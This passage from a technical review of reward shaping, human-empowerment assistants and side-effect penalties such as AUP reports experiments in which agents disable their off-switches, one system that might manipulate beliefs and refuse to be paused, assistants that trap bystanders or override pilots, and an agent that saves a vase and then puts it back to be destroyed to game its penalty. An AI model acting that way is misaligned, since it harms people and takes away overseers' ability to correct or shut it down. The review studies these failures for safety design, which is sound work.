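For the empowerment bonus in the workshop, ADOPS makes no correction until β is almost 1/18, the weight at which the plain bonus starts to change the optimum. At β = 0.1, finishing from S has a combined value of 1.1. Entering and then finishing has a value of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18, so ADOPS lowers the reward for entering by 0.08 + ε. It makes the same correction for every further move between benches.

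Finishing is then the best action again. An agent that stays forever collects 1.1 − 10ε, while one that finishes at once collects 1.1. With the ε of 0.0000001 used in the ADOPS experiments, the two totals would differ by one millionth, even though finishing earns the full task return and staying earns none of it. ADOPS keeps optimal actions ranked above suboptimal ones but can shrink the differences between them almost to zero, whereas potential-based shaping leaves every policy's shortfall from the optimum unchanged.

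A designer doesn't have the exact values for an optimal policy that this example uses, so the practical version estimates V, Q, Vᴵ and Qᴵ for the agent's current policy, with separate critic networks for the two kinds of reward. The proof first shows that an action is worse than the current policy under the combined reward exactly when it is worse for the task. It then assumes that training doesn't settle on an "unstable" policy, one where changing a single action would do no harm now and would be strictly better once the agent had made the change.

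An agent that always stays in the workshop shows why this assumption matters. At β = 0.1, staying is worth 2 in bonuses, while finishing from a bench is worth 1 + 0.2. Because finishing is better for the task, ADOPS raises its value by 0.8, which makes it equal to staying. The agent has no immediate reason to switch, but once it does finish, staying becomes the worse action. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm would try nearby policies and discover this. Their proof also assumes exact values, and they extend it to neural networks by assuming that the critics' estimates converge.

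### Long episodes in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the same paper, Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the intrinsic reward. They left the game's rewards unclipped because the usual clipping to between −1 and 1 can itself change the optimum, for instance by turning rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 both into 1.

PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation. Its policy almost immediately put nearly all its probability on one action, standing still. The cause was the factor 1/γⁿ⁻¹ in the last step's intrinsic reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 for intrinsic reward and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this factor can reach about 10¹⁹. In DoorKey, where episodes last at most 640 steps, it could reach only about 620 at γ = 0.99 and 25 at γ = 0.995.

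GRM did better with short delays in trial runs, and the full comparison used a delay of one. Over ten runs each, the normalised and unnormalised versions both scored significantly below plain RND. PIES, which gradually removes the bonus, did not beat plain RND either.

A converted bonus has to influence the agent for long enough for it to find task reward, even though chasing the bonus brings no lasting gain. If the bonus is cancelled after a short delay, the agent can soon learn that it is worthless. A longer delay gives the agent more time to explore, but the amount subtracted after D steps must be 1/γᴰ times the original bonus. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.1 after 10 steps, 2.7 after 100 and about 23,000 after 1,000. If finding the task reward takes thousands of steps, a delay long enough to preserve the bonus until then makes the cancellation very large.

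ADOPS avoids this factor because it doesn't cancel the whole reward. Forbes and colleagues ran it 20 times and also tested ADOPES, which starts with the plain bonus, while the critics' estimates are still poor, and phases in the full correction by the end of training. Both beat PBIM, GRM and PIES by statistically significant margins. ADOPES also beat plain RND (p = 0.038), but the advantage of ADOPS over RND was not significant.

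This is fairly weak evidence that a strict conversion can improve on the plain bonus, because it comes from one game and one of several comparisons. A third version, ADOPES with half the bonus weight, learned faster than the other runs, and Forbes and colleagues concluded that the default weight was probably too high. The plain RND agents used the default weight throughout, so tuning it might have removed some of the difference.

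### Potentials over the whole learning history

Lidayan and colleagues treat learning itself as a decision problem, which avoids cancelling rewards within each episode. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a state consists of the agent's physical state and everything it has observed so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in but has a prior probability for each possible one. A policy in this larger problem is a complete learning algorithm because it chooses each action based on all earlier experience.

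A potential φ(h) can then depend on the whole history h, including earlier episodes, and the shaping reward at each step is γφ(hₜ₊₁) − φ(hₜ). The discounted sum of these rewards telescopes to −φ(h₀), which is the same for every learning algorithm, so shaping preserves the set of algorithms with the highest expected return over the agent's lifetime. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward preserves this set for every such problem.

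This guarantee concerns the best way to learn, which doesn't always lead to the best policy. An optimal learner stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain, so it may never discover the best policy for its environment. The theorem therefore applies most directly to meta-learning, in which one algorithm trains another to learn well across many tasks.

They tested it on a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent divides ten pulls between two levers. One lever pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. This helped the meta-learner train agents that switched levers less often and still reached the optimal strategy. When the same count was used directly as a reward, the agents stuck with that lever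 even if it was the worse one. If an agent picks levers at random, the worse one pays out first in one case out of ten.

For an ordinary agent that has to end up with a good policy for one task, the potential must also be bounded and never fall during training. Over one episode of n steps, the shaping rewards still leave γⁿ times the final potential, and the agent can influence that term. But a bounded quantity that never falls eventually stops rising by any noticeable amount. So for any tolerance ε, the policy with the best shaped return is guaranteed to earn within ε of the best task return, but only after some point in training. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the shaping rewards that the agent would have received in the remaining steps.

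For example, in a task where only one of 100 levers gave a reward, the potential was the number of different levers tried so far. It encouraged the agent to try more levers than random exploration alone did, and it stopped affecting behaviour once the count levelled off. The agent then settled on the rewarded lever. When the agent instead received a bonus for varied recent pulls, it kept switching between that lever and others.

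The history-dependent potential that sped up learning in Mountain Car meets the same two requirements. This potential is the greatest displacement reached so far in training, which Lidayan and colleagues smoothed so that one lucky run would not immediately set the record. The car gets no extra penalty for rolling back to gain momentum, and over ten runs the agents did not develop the goal-avoiding behaviour that the plain displacement reward had caused.

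They also converted the curiosity reward in a small noisy-TV problem. Eight states form a line, with the task reward at the far end. At two states near the start, the agent can watch a screen, which moves it randomly between those two states. When the original curiosity reward was strong enough, the agent reliably chose the screen and earned almost no task reward. The conversion split curiosity into a state potential and a history potential. The state potential is the prediction error of a fixed model, and the history potential is the best accuracy a learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. With the converted reward, the agent did not get stuck at the screen, and it reached the task reward sooner than it did without any bonus.

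The speed gain is less informative than the escape from the screen, because Lidayan and colleagues set the fixed model's errors by hand. They chose zero at the start, 1 at the next three states and 3 at the last four, so the potential rises towards the reward. The errors of a model trained on real data might not follow that pattern.

They object to PBIM because it cancels all intrinsic reward at the end of an episode. This is inappropriate if the reward measures what the agent has learned, because the agent still has that knowledge when the next episode begins. Their own potential for levers tried or distance reached therefore carries over between episodes. The objection doesn't apply to rewards for a physical advantage that the agent loses when the episode ends. Accordingly, they set the potential to zero after the tenth pull in the bandit task, since the agent could no longer use anything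 it had learned.

### Applying the conversions to empowerment

Empowerment mostly measures a physical advantage of this kind. An agent at a bench loses its 2 bits of empowerment when the next episode puts it back at S, so it makes sense to cancel the bonus when the episode ends. Any knowledge of how to reach the bench carries over, but E(s) doesn't measure it.

PBIM and GRM can use maximal empowerment with only an estimate of it, although Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as the main exception to both methods because it may depend on the agent's future actions. Some measures of effective empowerment over several steps do have this dependence, because they score a state by the actions the agent goes on to take. Maximal empowerment depends only on what the agent *could* do. Once an algorithm has assigned a number to E(s), the agent's later actions in that episode can't change it, so a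 bonus of βE(s) meets the assumption.

That estimate may change during training, or even between adding a reward and cancelling it, without breaking the guarantee, because the algorithm cancels the amount it actually added. Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials works the same way. With a delay of one, GRM is essentially that rule, so a designer who already has E(s) gains little from GRM over using E(s) as an ordinary potential. A longer delay lets the empowerment reward influence the agent for longer, but makes the eventual cancellation larger.

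In the remote-control example, PBIM makes the direct route to the goal the best one again, but the agent receives a large penalty on arrival. The final intrinsic reward is −10.5β on the direct route and −22.9β after the detour to fetch the remote. With β = 0.1, the total reward at the goal, including the task reward of 1, is about −0.05 on the direct route and −1.29 after the detour. A learning agent could easily come to avoid the goal before it connects these penalties with the earlier bonuses. Subtracting the average bonus would reduce this problem.

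ADOPS has to estimate the task value and the intrinsic value of the current policy as well as E(s), but its proof makes no assumption about the form of the intrinsic reward, so it also covers effective empowerment. A changing estimate of E(s) is a greater problem for ADOPS, because the intrinsic critic has to relearn its values whenever the estimate shifts. Until it does, ADOPS may correct the wrong rewards or miss some that mislead the agent.

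The history-based guarantee for ordinary agents doesn't cover βE(s) directly, because empowerment falls whenever the agent moves to a state with less control. A designer could use the highest empowerment reached so far in training as the potential, as with displacement in Mountain Car. In the workshop, this potential would rise from β to 2β on the agent's first visit to a bench and then stay constant. But a bonus for the highest empowerment within each episode can make the agent stop at a bench in every episode.

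This potential would be vulnerable to errors in a learned estimate. If the network once overestimates a state at 3 bits, the record stays near 3, and the agent gets no further reward for reaching the benches. The task optimum is still preserved in the long run, but the agent loses the guidance. For an ordinary potential βE(s), Lidayan and colleagues' treatment of curiosity suggests the simpler approach of updating the estimate only between episodes.

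Potential-based shaping and ADOPS also remove the tie-breaking effect of a small empowerment bonus. In the locked-goal example, waiting at S and waiting at a bench then have the same value, so the shaped reward gives the agent no lasting reason to acquire control it doesn't need.

None of these papers tested a conversion on empowerment. Forbes and colleagues left that to future work and used visit counts and RND in their experiments. Lidayan and colleagues discuss what empowerment encourages, but they tested other rewards. Results for novelty may not carry over to empowerment, because a novelty bonus shrinks during training, and the amounts to cancel shrink with it. With empowerment, PBIM's penalty for finishing after a long stay at the benches would be as large in the last episode as in the first.

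## Terms that are meant to change the optimum: human empowerment and limits on the agent's power

A policy-invariant term preserves the best policy for the task reward even if the designer wrote the wrong task reward. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in three moves, knocking over a vase on the second, or in five moves by going around it. The designer forgot to include the vase in the task reward. At γ = 0.9 the short route returns 0.81 and the long one 0.656, so the best policy for the task reward breaks the vase.

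A penalty of c for breaking the vase makes the long route better once c exceeds about 0.17. If the designer instead gives every state with a broken vase a potential of −c, the robot loses 0.9c when it breaks the vase and gets c back at the goal, where the potential is zero. Discounted to the start, both amounts are 0.81c, so they cancel and the short route stays best for every c. Policy invariance therefore defeats the purpose of the term, which is to make the long route best. The potential could still steer a robot away from the vase while it is learning, but a fully trained robot would take the short route and break it.

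When an assistant doesn't know what its user wants, its task reward may cover only general goals such as avoiding collisions. If its reward for helping the user were policy-invariant, every policy that avoids collisions would remain optimal, including standing still.

This argument against invariance has limits. A designer who knows what the reward lacks can add it, so a general term is useful mainly against errors that nobody foresaw, and only if it tends to discourage them. If the task reward was already right, the agent loses task return with no benefit. The loss bound also limits how much an empowerment bonus can correct, because the bonus can't overturn an advantage in task return larger than γβEmax/(1 − γ). Sometimes a term can correct the agent's behavior without any loss of task return. If both routes took three moves, for example, any positive penalty would make the robot avoid the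 vase, and its policy would still be optimal for the task. The term would then be invariant in the subset sense but not in the strict sense.

### Rewarding an assistant for a person's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

R + βE_human(s),

where R covers general requirements and E_human is the person's empowerment over several steps. This is the empowerment bonus with the person in place of the agent.

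The usual alternative is to infer the person's goal from their movements and help them reach it. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results over 100 random goals with the person in the centre and a block on each side. The step counts exclude failed trials.

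| What the assistant does | Person reaches goal | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

An assistant that was wrong or unsure about the person's goal sometimes put a block on that goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the assistant never moved it. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but the person took nearly twice as many steps with it as with an assistant whose two candidate goals included the right one.

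Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers instead used the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated runs. With this bonus, successful landings rose from 17 to 33 per cent. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

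In tests with simulated pilots, an empowerment weight of 0.001 worked best out of a range from 0.00001 to 10. If the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Like the agent that never leaves the workshop, it kept its options open and didn't finish, but here the pilot, rather than the agent, failed the task.

### Measuring the control that people exert

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead. Their assistant's only reward is based on how much the person's current action reveals about the state a random number of steps later. To estimate this, they train neural networks to compare how likely that state is with and without knowledge of the person's action.

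They also prove a link between this quantity and the person's own reward. For γ close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (k/e) × the person's average return,

where k measures how strongly the person favours better actions. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average return. But the average is over possible goals, and the proof assumes that the person's reward is equally likely to be any of a very broad set covering all states. It gives no guarantee for the particular goal that a person has.

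They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table gives the average game reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

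The two competing methods did about as well as a random assistant or worse, so beating them is weak evidence that a method works. The margin over the random assistant, between 21 and 40 per cent, is more informative.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. A programmer who types predictable code exerts little control over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To build the training data, they take a point in an existing program and find the longest continuation for which

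−log(probability of the continuation) < η.

A language model supplies the probability, and the designer chooses the threshold η. The assistant is then trained to suggest exactly that continuation.

A simulated programmer helped by a small Llama model solved 17.6 per cent of 554 programming problems after this training, against 7.0 per cent with the best alternative. The gain was smaller with a different simulated programmer and a small Qwen model as the assistant. That pair solved 21.8 per cent, against 19.8 per cent with the best alternative, a difference of about one standard error.

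In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred the new assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the untrained model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. This is good evidence that the assistant was more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason, because programmers may simply like an assistant that stops when it is unsure. The threshold also relies on a rough upper bound on how much control the programmer has through the next token, and the method never measures control over the finished program.

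### When a person wants one thing

Keeping a person's options open can conflict with what that person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The child limits where they can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

In the workshop, an assistant rewarded only for a person's empowerment can do best by locking the person away from their goal. Suppose a person at a bench wants to go to G, and the assistant can lock the way there. If it leaves the way open, the person has 2 bits of empowerment, leaves at once and then has none. If it locks the way, the person can reach only the three benches, which gives 1.58 bits at every step forever, or a discounted total of 15.8 at γ = 0.9. If the assistant also received the person's reward of 1 for reaching G, it would leave the way open for any β below about 0.07, but the empowerment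 reward is meant for assistants that don't know the person's reward.

Measuring effective empowerment doesn't reliably prevent this. A person who always leaves at once transmits no information, so the assistant gets no reward for leaving the door open. If the same person wanders randomly among the benches when locked in, the assistant again gets 1.58 bits at every step.

Other definitions of disempowerment don't count options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines it by whether outcomes fit the person's own values rather than by the person's capacities. By this definition, the couple aren't disempowered by having the child they want, but the person locked in the workshop is disempowered. However, applying the definition requires judging what the person values, and empowerment appealed to designers because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

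The best argument for human empowerment is that an assistant can be confidently wrong about the goal it infers, and preserving the person's options usually lets them recover from its mistakes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and bases the system's decisions on human power. It argues from analyses of simple situations and a gridworld experiment that such systems might be safer than those that maximise an ordinary reward, because they would accept correction and ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes.

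The same paper acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, and sometimes refuse to be paused. It leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased total human power. But someone who tries to pause the system and fails has lost an important kind of control, even if total human power has increased.

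### People other than the user

An assistant that gives its user more control may take control from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this on five-by-five grids with an assistant and two people, a user and a bystander, who each had their own goals. They trained the assistant to maximise either the user's effective empowerment or progress towards the user's inferred goal. They compared the bystander's discounted total of effective empowerment with the total under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, over 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

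| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage and stood in it. In others it left the bystander trapped, because freeing it wouldn't help the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

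The definition counts any loss, however small. If an assistant's effect on the bystander were equally likely to be good or bad, the rate would be near 50 per cent, so the mid-range figures are hard to interpret. The difference between 27 and 96 per cent is much clearer, and it favours empowerment over goal inference.

The empowerment assistant harmed the bystander in 106 of another 110 layouts, where the players had to fetch a key before entering a goal. Yang and colleagues then trained assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts, with no significant change in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more task reward and the user earned less.

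Adding the two with equal weight is a choice about whose interests count, and it requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to derive the choice from stated principles, as theories of voting and welfare do. It proposes a fair aggregate of power across many people and over time. Such an aggregate makes the trade-off explicit, but the user may still have to give something up for the bystander.

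### Penalising changes in the agent's own power

Another approach limits how much the agent changes its own ability to pursue goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will notice and correct a wrong reward. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive equipment, and it fails if the agent has learned to avoid being shut down. Nobody knows in advance what the right reward is, but an action that makes it unattainable will often make many other goals unattainable too.

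Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore uses a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent doesn't try to maximise. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action a, and let Qᵢ(s, wait) be the best return after doing nothing for one step. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait),

where λ is the weight and both sums are over the auxiliary rewards. Doing nothing costs nothing. Any other action costs more the more it changes what the agent could achieve, whether up or down. Unlike a potential, the penalty never pays anything back. Turner and colleagues considered an older suggestion to penalise the agent's empowerment directly, but objected that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes actions.

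The AUP experiments used five small grids, each designed around one side effect. Without the penalty, the agent pushed a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be recovered, bumped into a person, and disabled its off-switch. With 30 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67, an AUP agent that planned with a perfect model achieved the best outcome on all five grids. On the off-switch grid, the best outcome was to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

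The other two grids tested whether the penalty itself caused strange behaviour, and variants of AUP showed how easily it can:

- One variant compared each state with the starting state. The agent stopped a pallet that was already moving, because the pallet's normal movement counted as a change.
- Another compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed.
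- A third penalised only losses of ability. The agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on increased its ability to pursue almost every goal.

AUP's greatest strength is that the designer doesn't have to list the side effects. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough in these tests. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later applied the method to four tasks in SafeLife, a set of much larger grid worlds based on Conway's *Game of Life*. They report that a single random auxiliary reward led the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

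### What the penalty misses

A comparison one step ahead can badly underestimate a delayed effect. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step earns the agent 1/(1 − γ) more than being shut down, or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the tests. But the formula compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and disabling it then, so the difference is only 1. As a result, the model-free version of AUP disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. The planning version solved this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice.

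Looking further ahead doesn't help penalize picking up a tool that the agent could pick up at any time. In the remote-control example, suppose the agent is next to the remote and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the lamp is on. Picking up the remote now instead of one step later brings that reward forward by one step, so the penalty before weighting is (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.004 at γ = 0.996. The remote will still be there however many steps the agent waits in the simulation. Breaking the lamp would reduce the auxiliary value to zero, for a penalty of 1. The formula therefore discourages destroying things far more than collecting tools.

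Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, that AUP measures what the agent could achieve and so can miss a bystander's loss of influence. A state may remain reachable even though the bystander's actions no longer affect whether it occurs.

### Choosing the variables and the weight

For either kind of term, the designer has to choose both whose power matters and which parts of the world to count. For the *Lunar Lander* copilot, only the craft's position counted. Yang and colleagues counted only each person's position three steps ahead, so their measure leaves out control over anything else. Myers and colleagues warn that if an assistant can restrict its own observations, it may increase its measured reward without helping the person.

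In AUP, the designer makes this choice by selecting the auxiliary rewards. Random rewards require no knowledge of the task, but Turner and colleagues suspect that a few relevant ones would work better when the agent can't observe its whole environment. They suggest first training the agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets. If the designer then gives it a more ambitious task, it will incur a penalty for disturbing anything those earlier goals depend on.

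The weight λ should reflect how much the designer distrusts the task reward, which is how Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it. If λ is too small, the side effects return. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends at the goal. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, which incurs a penalty of λ, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, a negative reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. This shows when the agent starts to work, but a designer can easily overlook a side effect nobody thought to check for.

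*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the system is running, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit protects people only from outcomes that someone can recognise as undesirable, and it does little to protect them if a single failure would be irreversible.
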